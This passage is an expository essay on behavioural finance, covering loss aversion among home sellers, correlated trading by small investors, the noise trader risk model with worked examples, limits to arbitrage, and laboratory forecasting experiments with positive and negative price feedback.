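Individual errors are less likely to cancel out in housing, because home prices in a city tend to rise and fall together. Prices of flats in Boston rose about 170% between 1982 and 1989 and then fell more than 40% in four years. In *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior* (2001), Genesove and Mayer studied nearly 5,800 listings in the city centre from 1990 to 1997. In 55% of them, the flat was worth less than its owner had paid.

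Owners facing a loss raised their asking price by 25 to 35% of the gap between the price they had paid and the flat's current value. An owner who had paid $220,000 for a flat now worth $200,000 would ask about $5,000 to $7,000 more than a neighbour with an identical flat and no loss. Part of this increase remained after bargaining, with selling prices higher by 3 to 18% of the gap, though the lower figure could be due to chance. These owners also waited longer to sell, as a 10% gap reduced the chance of selling in any given week by 3 to 6%.

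The results are ranges because nobody can observe everything that makes a flat valuable. If two flats look identical on paper but one has a fine view, its owner probably paid more and can reasonably ask more. A researcher who doesn't know about the view will mistake the difference for loss aversion, so the 35% estimate is too high. For their other estimate, Genesove and Mayer treat an unusually high purchase price as a sign of quality. But some buyers had overpaid, so this method overcorrects and the resulting 25% is too low.

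Owner-occupiers reacted about twice as strongly as people who had bought flats as investments. Both groups seemed to measure losses without adjusting for inflation.

High asking prices could also result from a forecasting error, if owners hadn't accepted how far the market had fallen. The Boston data can't easily rule this out. A later comment, also called *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior*, argues that loss aversion cannot explain the finding at all.

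### Danish homes that sold for exactly the purchase price

*Reference Dependence in the Housing Market*, by Andersen, Badarinza and colleagues (2022), uses much richer data, including more than 5.5 million yearly observations of Danish homes. They too found that asking prices rose steeply with an owner's potential loss and hardly changed with a potential gain. But they point out that this pattern alone doesn't prove loss aversion. A seller who owes a large mortgage may need a high price to afford the deposit on another home. And in some markets, cutting the asking price below a certain level doesn't attract more buyers, so even a seller without loss aversion would have no reason to go lower.

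Their best evidence for loss aversion is an unusual number of homes that sold for exactly what the owner had paid. An owner who merely overestimated her home's value would have no special reason to hold out for that price, but an owner who hates losses would. In their model, only loss aversion produces this spike.

They estimate that a loss hurts sellers about 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases them, close to the 2.25 from the 1992 experiments. The estimate depends on how well sellers can control the final price. If sellers can hit their target exactly, modest loss aversion would explain the spike. They get 2.5 by assuming that many sellers miss their target because they have to bargain, which would also explain why an unusual number of sales fall slightly above the purchase price.

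Mortgage constraints don't seem to account for the result. Steegmans and Hassink (2025) studied the Netherlands, where buyers did not need a deposit. Loss aversion still raised selling prices there, and its effect was about twice as large as the effect of owing more than the home was worth.

### A market full of reluctant sellers

When most owners face losses, their reluctance to sell affects the number of sales as well as prices. In 1992, near the bottom of the Boston market, new asking prices were about 35% above expected selling prices, and fewer than 30% of flats sold within 180 days. By 1997, the gap had fallen to 12%, and more than 60% sold in that time. Loss aversion explains only part of this. Andersen and colleagues attribute slightly more of the link between prices and sales to the need for a deposit than to loss aversion.

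Much of the damage does not show up in the prices of completed sales. Hurmeranta and Lyytikäinen, in *Nominal Loss Aversion in the Housing Market and Household Mobility*, note that owners who avoid selling at a loss may stay in homes that no longer suit them, and that this can affect the labour market. If a family turns down a job in another city rather than sell, the sales figures don't record it.

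Badarinza, Ramadorai and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioral lock-in*, put loss-averse owners into a model of the British housing market. The model's predictions match differences in price growth and sales between regions and over time. The model also implies that general inflation can affect how many people move. In the earlier example, the owner paid $220,000 for a flat now worth $200,000. If all prices and wages rise by 3% a year, the flat will be worth $220,000 after a little over three years. The owner could then sell without a nominal loss, even though the flat's real value would not have changed.

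## Small investors' trades: mistakes that many people share

Economists have two arguments that share prices can be roughly right even if small investors aren't sensible. One is that small investors' mistakes cancel, because one person's foolish purchase offsets another's foolish sale. The other is that better-informed traders profit by betting against any remaining mistake, and their trades push the price back. Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of this second argument in 1953, saying that speculators can make prices less stable only if they tend to buy high and sell low, and that people who do this lose money until they no longer affect prices. Muth made a similar profit argument about farm prices. According to Barberis, economists accepted the argument for many years, which slowed research on investor psychology.

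Rubinstein (2001), in *Rational Markets*, uses both defences and shows how well averaging can work with the story of a lost submarine. The USS Scorpion disappeared in 1968 within a circle 20 miles wide, and a five-month search failed to find it. A Navy scientist then asked a group of experts to bet on what had happened, and the average of their answers was within 220 yards of the wreck. Small investors' mistakes may be less independent, since these investors read the same headlines and look at the same price charts.

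### Do small investors buy the same shares?

One way to test whether investors choose independently is to divide them at random into two groups and work out, for each share and month, what percentage of each group's trades were purchases. If their choices are independent, the first group's percentages won't help predict the second's. But if both groups favour the same shares month after month, something is influencing them in common.

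In *Systematic noise*, Barber, Odean and Zhu (2009) analysed the trades of 66,465 households at an American discount broker and 665,533 investors at another large broker, covering most of the 1990s. They found that individuals' trades were highly correlated. If small investors as a group bought more of a share than they sold one month, they usually did so again the next.

Dorn, Huberman and Sengmueller (2008), in *Correlated Trading and Returns*, measured the effect using more than 37,000 clients of a German discount broker from 1998 to 2000. For each share, they calculated what fraction of the clients who traded it were net buyers. They subtracted the balance of buying and selling across all shares, so that a general rush into the market would not count. They also subtracted the imbalance that chance would produce. With only ten traders, for example, independent choices give an average split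 of about 62 to 38.

After these corrections, 57% of the German clients were on the same side in a typical share and quarter, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen independently. An earlier study of American pension funds had found only 50.1%. In the quarters when the most German clients traded a given share, the split was almost 60 to 40.

A split of 57 to 43 matters a great deal in a large crowd. If 10,000 people trade a share independently, the numbers of buyers and sellers typically differ by about 100. If 57% of them buy, the difference is 1,400. As with Muth's farmers, a tiny correlation is enough to produce a gap this large, here only about 0.02 between any two people's trades.

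### Why they move together

Some of the similarity in investors' trades is mechanical. Investors often leave standing instructions with a broker to sell if the price reaches a certain level, and a sudden rise can trigger instructions that people gave weeks apart. Savings plans also buy on fixed dates. But the clients mostly traded alike because they were placing similar bets. Dorn and colleagues found that even after they set the standing instructions aside, speculative trades moved together 20 to 50% more than trades with motives such as regular saving.

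Barber and colleagues point to psychological habits to explain why the American investors traded alike. People expect a share that has done well to keep doing well, overlook shares that nobody is talking about, and avoid selling at a loss, which is called the disposition effect. Barber and colleagues concluded that the investors were not mainly following institutions, responding to taxes or becoming more and less cautious together.

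*Systematic Noise* (Barber, Odean and Zhu, 2006), an earlier version of the study, reports that small investors bought shares with strong past returns and shares with unusually heavy trading. Their purchases were also concentrated in fewer shares than their sales. Limited attention can explain the difference, because a buyer has thousands of shares to choose from and may consider only those in the news, while a seller usually chooses among the few she owns.

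The drug company EntreMed is an example of shared attention. *Behavioral Finance* (Hirshleifer, 2015) describes how its share price jumped by about 600% in one weekend after information about a cancer drug was republished, even though that information had been public for five months.

Mullainathan and Thaler note in *Behavioral Economics* that the shares individual investors buy go on to do worse than the shares they sell. This is hard to explain if investors make similar trades because they have learned the same useful fact. The German clients' choices looked better in the short run. The third of shares they bought most aggressively on speculation beat the third they sold most heavily by 1.7% on the same day, and stayed ahead for a time afterwards. Dorn and colleagues think the clients' own continued buying probably pushed up the prices. A shared mood that first raises prices and later fades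 would produce both results, although they come from different investors and periods.

The first defence therefore looks weak for small investors. But if the people who sold them those shares were well informed and had enough money, the price may not have moved much.

### A safe share with a risky price

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1990) built a model in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* to study why better-informed traders don't fully correct prices. The model also includes noise traders, who act on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. The name is confusing here because these traders all make the same mistake, so it doesn't average out.

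The model has two investments. One is like a savings account, which always costs 1 and pays interest of r a year. The other is a share that also pays r a year without risk, so it is also worth 1. There is one share per investor. Everyone buys this year and must sell next year to a new generation of investors. A fraction μ of each generation are noise traders, who overestimate next year's share price by ρ, an error that varies from year to year around an average of ρ*. The remaining investors are informed and forecast correctly.

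The share's dividend is certain, but its resale price depends on next year's mood. Let a be the extra yearly return, beyond the savings account's, that an investor demands for holding one share. Someone who expects twice that return holds two shares. Informed investors expect the true extra return, and noise traders expect ρ more. Since people must hold one share each on average,

true extra return + μρ = a.

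In a year of average mood, call the price p*. Investors rightly expect it to be p* again next year, so a shareholder receives r and gives up interest of rp*. The true extra return is r − rp*. Putting this into the first equation gives

p* = 1 + μρ*/r − a/r.

When the mood is unusual, next year's expected price is still p*, so today's price has to do all the adjusting. It differs from p* by μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r), and the full price is

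p = 1 + μ(ρ − ρ*)/(1 + r) + μρ*/r − a/r.

This is the published formula, in which

a = 2γμ²σ²/(1 + r)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise traders' error and γ measures how much investors dislike risk.

The first term after the 1 is the effect of a temporary shared error on the price. Suppose noise traders are 10% of investors, the interest rate is 5%, and noise traders usually overestimate next year's price by 2% of the share's true value. If they overestimate it by 7% one year, the extra 5 percentage points raise the price by 0.1 × 0.05/1.05, or about 0.5%, above its usual level.

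The next term is the lasting shared error:

0.10 × 0.02/0.05 = 0.04.

Before any discount for risk, the price is 4% too high. A permanent error of 2 points has about eight times the effect of a temporary error of 5 points. When the error is permanent, later buyers will overpay too, so anyone who buys today can count on reselling at an inflated price.

The last term is the discount for the risk that moods will change. Informed investors think the share is too expensive, and optimistic noise traders think it is too cheap, but neither group bets without limit, because next year's mood could cause either a loss. If a is 0.1 percentage points, the discount is 0.1/5, or 2%, which leaves the price 2% too high. If a is 0.2 points, the discount is 4% and the average price is right, even though a tenth of the market is always too optimistic. With a larger discount, the share is too cheap.

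The discount grows with the square of the proportion of investors who are noise traders. If that proportion doubles from 10% to 20%, the lasting error doubles from 4% to 8%, but a 2% discount quadruples to 8%. In this case, more optimists make the share cheaper, so a survey showing that investors are too optimistic would not establish that prices are too high.

### If the mistakes were independent

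Suppose instead that there are 10,000 noise traders, whose errors are unrelated, average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Averaging their errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points. Because these traders make up 10% of the market, they move the price by only about 0.02%. The resale price hardly varies, so the discount for risk nearly disappears. But if the traders all shared a lasting optimism of 2 points, the price would still be about 4% too high.

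People can also share a mistake about one company that is unrelated to their mistakes about others. An informed trader can then spread her bets over many companies. With 100 equal bets whose risks are unrelated, the typical swing in her total return is a tenth of the swing on a single bet, so she can bet much more on each company. De Long and colleagues say that informed traders would remove such mispricing if each company were small compared with the market. Noise traders create a risk that nobody can diversify away only if they are wrong about many shares at once.

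Dorn and colleagues cite research on clients of the same American discount broker, which found that the balance of small investors' purchases and sales helped explain monthly share returns beyond what standard risk factors could.

### Can noise traders earn more than informed ones?

In the model, noise traders can earn more than informed investors, although Friedman expected people who make prices less stable to lose money. Suppose the share is worth $100, noise traders are again 10% of the market, and investors demand an extra $1 a year to hold one share. In half the years, noise traders overestimate next year's price by $5, and in the other half they underestimate it by $1. The lasting error adds $4 to the price and the discount for risk subtracts $20, so the average price is $84.

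The table shows what each investor should expect to earn above the interest on savings:

| Noise traders' forecast | True extra return per share | Informed investor holds | Informed investor earns | Noise trader holds | Noise trader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 too high | $0.50 | 0.5 shares | $0.25 | 5.5 shares | $2.75 |
| $1 too low | $1.10 | 1.1 shares | $1.21 | 0.1 shares | $0.11 |
| Average | $0.80 | 0.8 shares | $0.73 | 2.8 shares | $1.43 |

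The noise traders' timing is bad. They own 5.5 shares when each one pays an extra 50 cents and hardly any when it pays $1.10, as Friedman would have predicted. But they own far more shares on average than informed investors do, and shares pay well because everyone fears the noise traders' next change of mood. Noise traders who are pessimistic on average can't earn more than informed investors, because they own too few shares. Those who are much too optimistic can't either, because they bid the price up until the extra return disappears.

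### How much this result proves

In the model, noise traders earn more but are worse off, because they take more risk than their extra earnings justify. They may also end up poor. Suppose a strategy multiplies an investor's money by 1.8 in a good year and by 0.4 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The average gain is 10%, but one good year and one bad year leave her with 72 cents for every dollar. After many years, a few lucky people would be very rich and nearly everyone else would be ruined. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that market selection could work against noise traders in this way, and say they found no workable method of including it in the model.

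They also let new investors copy the previous generation. Noise traders can survive or even take over the market if newcomers copy whichever strategy earned more, but they gradually disappear if newcomers allow for risk. Real investors probably do some of each, since fund advertisements quote past returns and it takes some effort to find out how much risk a fund took to earn them.

The size of the required reward is a more serious problem. In the example, the noise traders' moods move the price by only about 29 cents in either direction, and nobody would demand an extra dollar a year to bear that risk. Other numbers would lead to the same problem, because when moods are independent from year to year, the formula implies that noise traders earn more only if a is more than twice the standard deviation of the price. By comparison, Barberis reports that American shares have returned a little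 over 5 percentage points a year more than Treasury bills over the past century, and yearly share returns typically vary by several times that amount.

De Long and colleagues point out that longer-lasting moods make the result easier to obtain. If nine tenths of one year's mood carries over to the next, the value of a has to be only about 0.7 times the standard deviation. Risky dividends also make it easier, because they give investors another reason to demand an extra return. But noise traders would then earn more partly by bearing a risk that somebody has to bear, which is much less of a challenge to Friedman.

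Prices can stay wrong even if noise traders lose money, as long as new ones keep arriving. Hirshleifer notes that inexperienced investors bring new money to the market every day. He adds that money moves slowly towards better investors because a few years of results depend so much on luck. An investor whose skill adds 2 percentage points a year, and whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, would need about 400 years of results before her average return was two standard errors above zero.

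### Traders who were right and lost money

Pairs of investments whose relative value everyone knows provide the clearest evidence that correction has limits. Royal Dutch and Shell Transport agreed in 1907 to merge their interests in a ratio of 60 to 40, but their shares continued to trade separately. Royal Dutch's total market value should therefore have been 1.5 times Shell's. Mullainathan and Thaler report that the actual ratio deviated from this by more than 35%, and that taxes and trading costs could not explain the gap.

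Suppose Royal Dutch is 10% too expensive relative to Shell. A trader buys $1 million of Shell and sells $1 million of borrowed Royal Dutch shares, expecting to profit when the gap closes. If the gap widens to 15%, she loses about $45,000. If she put up only $100,000 of her own money, she has lost almost half of it, even though she was right about what the shares were worth.

Something similar happened in the summer of 1998, when the gap widened just as hedge funds were trying to turn their investments into cash. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny had described the danger a year earlier. Most professional traders invest other people's money, and clients tend to withdraw it after losses. So when a price moves further from its true value, traders betting on a correction have less money to bet with. Mullainathan and Thaler say that Shleifer and Vishny essentially predicted the collapse of the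 hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

Closed-end funds provide similar evidence about small investors, who own most of them. Such a fund publishes a list of the shares it holds, but an investor who wants her money back has to sell her stake to someone else, often for much less than the underlying shares are worth. Fees could explain a steady discount, but they don't explain why investors ever pay a premium for a new fund, or why different funds' discounts widen and narrow together. De Long and colleagues attribute the average discount to small investors' changing moods, which make the stake riskier than the shares it represents. In their account, new funds start when small investors are unusually optimistic.

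This explanation depends on how long traders can wait. Someone who never had to sell could buy the stake for $85, sell borrowed shares worth $100, and keep the $15, using the fund's dividends to pay the dividends owed on the borrowed shares. A manager whose clients review her results every three years can't wait indefinitely. Discounts do narrow considerably when a fund announces that investors can soon withdraw their money at full value, because traders then know how long they have to wait.

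Informed traders may even push a wrong price further from the true value, so more professional money does not necessarily correct prices. Mullainathan and Thaler argue that a clever speculator near the start of the Dutch tulip mania would have made more money by buying tulips than by betting against them. Hirshleifer adds that money managers often go along with their clients' mistaken beliefs to attract more money from them.

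### Wrong prices that few can profit from

Rubinstein's best reply accepts that some prices may be wrong. He calls a market "minimally rational" if prices differ from those that rational investors would set but offer rational investors no unusual profits. For instance, a share might be overpriced when borrowing it to sell costs too much. Closed-end fund discounts are consistent with a minimally rational market if nobody can make money from them.

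Rubinstein's main evidence is the record of professional fund managers. Michael Jensen found in the 1960s that the average American fund trailed the market by about the amount of its fees and trading costs. In Rubinstein's own comparison, covering the fifteen years to July 1999, a Vanguard index fund returned 17.94% a year, roughly 2.5 percentage points more than the median fund in its category. It ranked sixth out of about 80 funds, or sixth out of about 120 after a rough adjustment for funds that had closed.

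The economist Richard Roll objected that this proves little, because if funds are average investors, they must earn the average return minus their costs, whether or not prices are right. Rubinstein answered that fund managers should be better than average, since they spend far more on research and trade on a large scale. He thinks they waste most of this effort because each is too confident of finding something valuable, like miners who keep digging in a nearly exhausted gold mine. Their research then makes prices more accurate than they would be if investors did only as much research as was profitable.

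The funds' record is strong evidence that the market is hard to beat, but weaker evidence that prices are right, because De Long's model also predicts that managers with short horizons will leave much of a mispricing uncorrected. De Long's model and the view that prices are right differ about Royal Dutch and Shell, whose share prices were plainly inconsistent with each other even though betting on a correction was dangerous.

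The difference hardly matters to someone saving for retirement, since an index fund is sensible either way. It matters more for models of investment. A company whose shares are 25% too expensive can raise the same amount of money by selling 20% fewer of them. It may then build a factory that it could not have justified at the right share price, even if no trader ever profits from the mistake.

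## Laboratory markets: when prices correct mistakes and when they feed them

Nobody knows the true value of an ordinary share, so it is hard to prove that investors' shared mistakes have made its price wrong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by creating a market and choosing the right price themselves. *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009) used two kinds of experimental market. A higher average forecast lowered the price in one and raised it in the other.

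Economists call this a learning-to-forecast experiment, because the participants only forecast and a computer does the producing, buying and selling. The sessions took place in Amsterdam in 2003 with 78 people, mostly economics students.

### One equation with two signs

Each market had six people, who forecast its price in each of 50 rounds. They could see past prices and their own past forecasts, but not one another's forecasts. They knew roughly how the market worked but not its equation. A perfect forecast earned half a euro, and the payment fell with the square of the error, reaching zero for errors of 7 or more.

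Six of the thirteen markets had negative feedback, in which a higher forecast lowers the price, as in Muth's farm market. The other seven had positive feedback, as in a share market, where investors who expect a high price buy more and push it up. With F for the average forecast and u for a small random shock with a standard deviation of 0.5, the equations were

negative feedback: p = 60 − (20/21)(F − 60) + u,

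positive feedback: p = 60 + (20/21)(F − 60) + u.

In both markets, 60 is the only average forecast that comes true on average. The fraction 20/21 is 1/1.05, which comes from an interest rate of 5% per round. In the share market, the price is the sum of next round's expected price and 3, divided by 1.05. The 3 is the average dividend less a reward for risk.

Suppose the average forecast is 70 and there is no random shock. Under negative feedback the price is 60 − 9.52 = 50.48, and under positive feedback it is 69.52. The second round depends on how people use what they have just seen:

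| Forecast for the second round | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last price | Forecast 50.48, price 69.07 | Forecast 69.52, price 69.07 |
| Halfway between the last price and the last forecast | Forecast 60.24, price 59.77 | Forecast 69.76, price 69.30 |

If everyone uses the last price as their forecast, both markets are equally far from 60 after two rounds, and both take about 14 rounds to halve their original distance from it. Forecasting the midpoint between the last price and the last forecast brings the price almost to 60 at once under negative feedback, because the two lie on opposite sides of 60. Under positive feedback they lie on the same side, so using the midpoint hardly helps.

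### Quick agreement on the wrong price

In the negative-feedback markets, prices swung widely at first and then settled close to 60 within five or six rounds, as Hommes (2013) reports in *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria*. The six forecasts took about ten rounds to agree. In the positive-feedback markets, people agreed within two or three rounds, but on a wrong price. In most of these markets the price then rose and fell slowly around 60, and in a few it stayed above 60 for long periods.

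The team's first write-up, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), left out the opening rounds and tested whether each market's average price was consistent with 60 over many stretches of the data. The tests rejected 60 in 7% of cases under negative feedback and 98.5% under positive feedback. The contrast is very large, though the tests are far from independent because the stretches overlap. Even under negative feedback, prices often varied more than the random shocks alone would explain.

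Starting prices mattered under positive feedback. Both markets whose first price was more than 20 away from 60 later swung strongly, while the three calmest markets had all started closer to 60. One person's wild forecast in round 7 disrupted a positive-feedback market so much that its price moved by an average of about 37 from one round to the next. Several participants later admitted to mistakes, mostly typing errors. Similar mistakes under negative feedback disturbed the price only briefly.

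### Accurate forecasts of a wrong price

Most people in the positive-feedback markets earned close to the maximum. If all six forecast 70, the price is 69.52 and each forecast error is only −0.48, which costs each person about a quarter of a cent. Under negative feedback the same forecasts produce an error of −19.52, and nobody earns anything. In general, if everyone forecasts d above 60, the forecast error is

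−d/21 under positive feedback,

−41d/21 under negative feedback.

The same shared mistake therefore causes an error 41 times as large under negative feedback. Hommes calls prices like 69.52 "almost self-fulfilling".

This complicates the usual tests for bias. The average forecast of 70 would look nearly unbiased because the mistake has moved the price towards the forecast, yet the price is 9.5 too high. The problem is less serious for analysts' profit forecasts, since a company's profit depends much less on what analysts expect. But accurate forecasts of next month's share price would be poor evidence that the price is right.

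In their 2004 write-up, Heemeijer and colleagues also measured how alike the errors were by splitting the squared errors into scatter and the error of the average forecast, as in the example of the emperor's height. After they removed rounds with obvious slips, the error of the average made up more than 60% of the total in both designs, and almost 80% under negative feedback. They see this as evidence that people coordinated blindly.

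That reading is doubtful for the negative-feedback markets, because a high share can also mean that everybody has found the right answer. If all six people forecast 60, the only error left is the random shock, which is the same for everyone, so the shared part is 100%. Patterns in the prices are better evidence of shared mistakes. In all seven positive-feedback markets, an above-average price tended to be followed by another above-average price. Two of the six negative-feedback markets showed no such dependence, and in the other four prices tended to alternate.

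### Trends that reward the people who follow them

Heemeijer and colleagues estimated a forecasting rule for each of the 78 participants. A linear formula using the last three prices and the person's last three forecasts worked well for 71 of them. The rules differed between the two designs mainly in how people used the latest price change. Most people expected it to continue under positive feedback, but most did not under negative feedback.

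Following a trend works well under positive feedback. Suppose the price has just risen from 52 to 54, and everyone forecasts the next price by adding 1.3 times the latest change to the latest price. The next three forecasts are 56.6, 60.35 and 64.98, and without random shocks the prices are 56.76, 60.33 and 64.74. No forecast is off by more than a quarter of a point, yet the price rises past 60. Under negative feedback, the same rule gives forecasts of 56.6 and 75.25, but the prices are 63.24 and 45.48, so people would quickly drop it.

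Hommes explains the results with a model in which forecasters switch towards whichever of four simple rules has been most accurate. In its simulation of the negative-feedback market, more than 90% of forecasters soon use a rule that averages the last price and the last forecast. Under positive feedback, trend-following rules become dominant. The model fits the prices well, though its four rules and several adjustable parameters make a good fit easier to achieve.

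People may not even need to behave differently in the two markets. In slides commenting on the experiment, Kirchkamp, in *Discussion of “Price Stability and Volatility in Markets”*, put a single rule through both equations:

new forecast = ½ × last forecast + ½ × [last price + ½ × (last price − price two rounds earlier)].

If the average forecast has been 70 for three rounds and people then adopt this rule, seven rounds later the average falls to 59.9 under negative feedback and 67.6 under positive feedback. Much of the difference in prices can therefore come from the market itself, even if people think equally carefully in both markets.

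### How much a few naive people matter

None of the participants knew at the start that 60 was the right price. Whether a few well-informed people would have corrected the price also depends on the sign of the feedback. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, studied markets that mix sophisticated and naive people, and Hommes (2011) uses their argument to explain the Amsterdam results.

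A simple version uses the same two equations. A fraction m of people always forecast d above 60. The rest are sophisticated and correctly foresee the price, including the effect of the naive forecasts on it. Let x be the distance of the price from 60, and let s be the slope, either 20/21 or −20/21. The average forecast is then md + (1 − m)x above 60, so

x = s[md + (1 − m)x],

which gives

x = smd/[1 − s(1 − m)].

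With d = 10, the price is wrong by these amounts:

| Naive share | If their effect matched their number | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.51 too low | 6.67 too high |
| 50% | 4.76 | 3.23 too low | 9.09 too high |
| 100% | 9.52 | 9.52 too low | 9.52 too high |

Under positive feedback, a naive tenth of the people cause 70% of the mispricing that would occur if everyone were naive. A sophisticated person knows that 60 is the right price, but she also knows that the others will push it up, so her most accurate forecast is 66.67. That forecast pushes the price up too. Under negative feedback, she forecasts slightly below 60, which offsets part of the naive people's mistake.

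Actions are strategic complements when people gain by moving in the same direction as others, and strategic substitutes when they gain by moving in the opposite direction. Muth's argument that informed people would remove a shared error is therefore much stronger for farms, where actions are substitutes, than for shares, where they can be complements. Unlike the forecasters in Amsterdam, real share traders can bet against a price they think is too high, though noise traders make such bets risky.

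*Rational Expectations in the Aggregate*, a related paper by Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), compares markets where each person's expectation is right with markets where expectations are right only on average. The two typically settle at systematically different outcomes. They would give the same price in the Amsterdam equations, where forecasts affect the price only through their average, but few real markets are that simple.

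### Cutting prices after a fall in the money supply

Feedback also affects how quickly an economy adjusts when the money supply changes. If the money supply halves and every firm halves its price, sales can stay the same. But a firm that expects its competitors to cut their prices slowly may want to cut its own slowly too.

Suppose the right price falls from 100 to 50, and a firm expects the others to charge 80. Its best price might be 50 + 0.8 × 30 = 74 if prices are complements, or 50 − 0.8 × 30 = 26 if they are substitutes. If all firms hold this expectation, the average price with complements is 74, close enough to 80 that the expectation looks sensible. With substitutes the average is 26, and all the firms can see that they were badly wrong.

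In *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, Fehr and Tyran (2008) ran such a price-setting experiment with both kinds of incentive. With substitutes, people looked ahead and changed their expectations readily, and prices adjusted extremely quickly. With complements, expectations followed past prices and were slow to change. Prices also adjusted very slowly, which had relatively large effects on the experiment's real economy.

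This is evidence against a purely mechanical explanation like Kirchkamp's single rule. Still, people who are hurt immediately by a bad forecast have more reason to think ahead, so the greater rationality that Fehr and Tyran found with substitutes may itself result from the feedback.

### A large change that hardly shows

In *Individual expectations, limited rationality and aggregate outcomes*, Bao, Hommes and colleagues (2012) changed the right price during a forecasting experiment. It started at 56, fell to 41 after about a third of the rounds, and later rose to 62. Hommes gives the adjustment times for eight markets with negative feedback and eight with positive feedback. Under negative feedback, the price reached its new level within five or six rounds, while individual forecasts took about ten to converge. Under positive feedback, forecasts converged within three or four rounds, but the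 price moved only slowly towards its new level. The price underreacted at first and overreacted later, as professional forecasts of output did after news of an oil shortage.

The equations explain the underreaction. Suppose everyone keeps forecasting 56 when the right price falls to 41. The market price then drops to 55.3 under positive feedback and to 26.7 under negative feedback. Participants in the positive-feedback markets therefore had far less warning that anything had changed.

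Real share prices can underreact to news in the same way. With 5% interest, a share that pays a risk-adjusted 2.80 a year forever is worth 56. If the payment falls permanently to 2.05, the share is worth 41. But buyers who still expect to resell it for 56 a year later will pay 55.3, so the price at first falls by about 1%, although the share's value has fallen by more than a quarter.

### Would other markets behave this way?

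Kirchkamp asked how much depends on the fraction 20/21, and the answer is a great deal. With a slope of one half, a shared forecast of 70 would give a price of 65, and people would soon notice their mistake. *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games* (2010) compares the Amsterdam type of market with games in which people try to guess a fraction of the average guess, such as two thirds. Choices in the games usually converge quickly, and the strength of the feedback turned out to be essential to the difference between the two. If people repeat the last outcome, ten rounds shrink a gap of 10 to 0.17 with a slope of two thirds, but only to 6.1 with a slope of 20/21. A slope near 1 is reasonable for shares, because their price today depends heavily on what buyers expect to resell them for.

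Many markets combine positive and negative feedback. *When Speculators Meet Constructors*, by Bao and Hommes, studies experimental housing markets in which speculators add positive feedback and builders add negative feedback. If speculators alone would produce a slope of 0.95 and builders subtract 0.45, the overall slope is 0.5.

Negative feedback can also be too strong. Hommes describes farm-market experiments in which supply responded so steeply to expected prices that forecasts were still volatile after 50 rounds. The average price was close to the right one, but prices varied much more than they would have under rational expectations.

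Another objection is that the participants knew too little to find the right answer, since the experimenters had withheld the equations so that 60 would not be an obvious choice. But in earlier share-market experiments, having the information to calculate the value was evidently not enough. People knew the average dividend and the interest rate, and dividing the first by the second gives 60. Those markets also included computer traders who always forecast 60 and had more influence the further the price moved from 60, yet some prices kept swinging. In a market without the computer traders, the price rose above 900, more than fifteen times the right value, before it reached the limit of 1,000 and crashed.

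Six people is also a very small group. If one of them types 600 instead of 60, the average forecast rises by 90 and the price moves by about 86. With 600 people, the same typo would move it by less than 1. But a larger group would not by itself remove a trend that everyone follows. Fifty rounds may also be too few. In the 2004 write-up, Heemeijer and colleagues thought most positive-feedback prices were slowly approaching 60 and might have reached it with more time.

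Experimenters have also applied the method to inflation. In one experiment that Hommes describes, inflation and output depended on the participants' forecasts, and a computerised central bank raised its interest rate by 1.5 points for every point of extra inflation. This weakened the positive feedback, and inflation settled at the bank's target after some swings. In later experiments, inflation settled at the target only if the bank raised its rate by more than inflation had risen, and even then not always.

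Such results may apply less well to households. Cornand and Hubert (2022), in *Information Frictions Across Various Types of Inflation Expectations*, compared laboratory forecasts with American surveys. Disagreement among laboratory participants was about as low as among central bankers and professional forecasters, and much lower than among households and firms. Participants look at a short list of past figures and earn money for using it well. A shopper who has never looked up the inflation rate may not notice the trend that a laboratory forecaster would follow.
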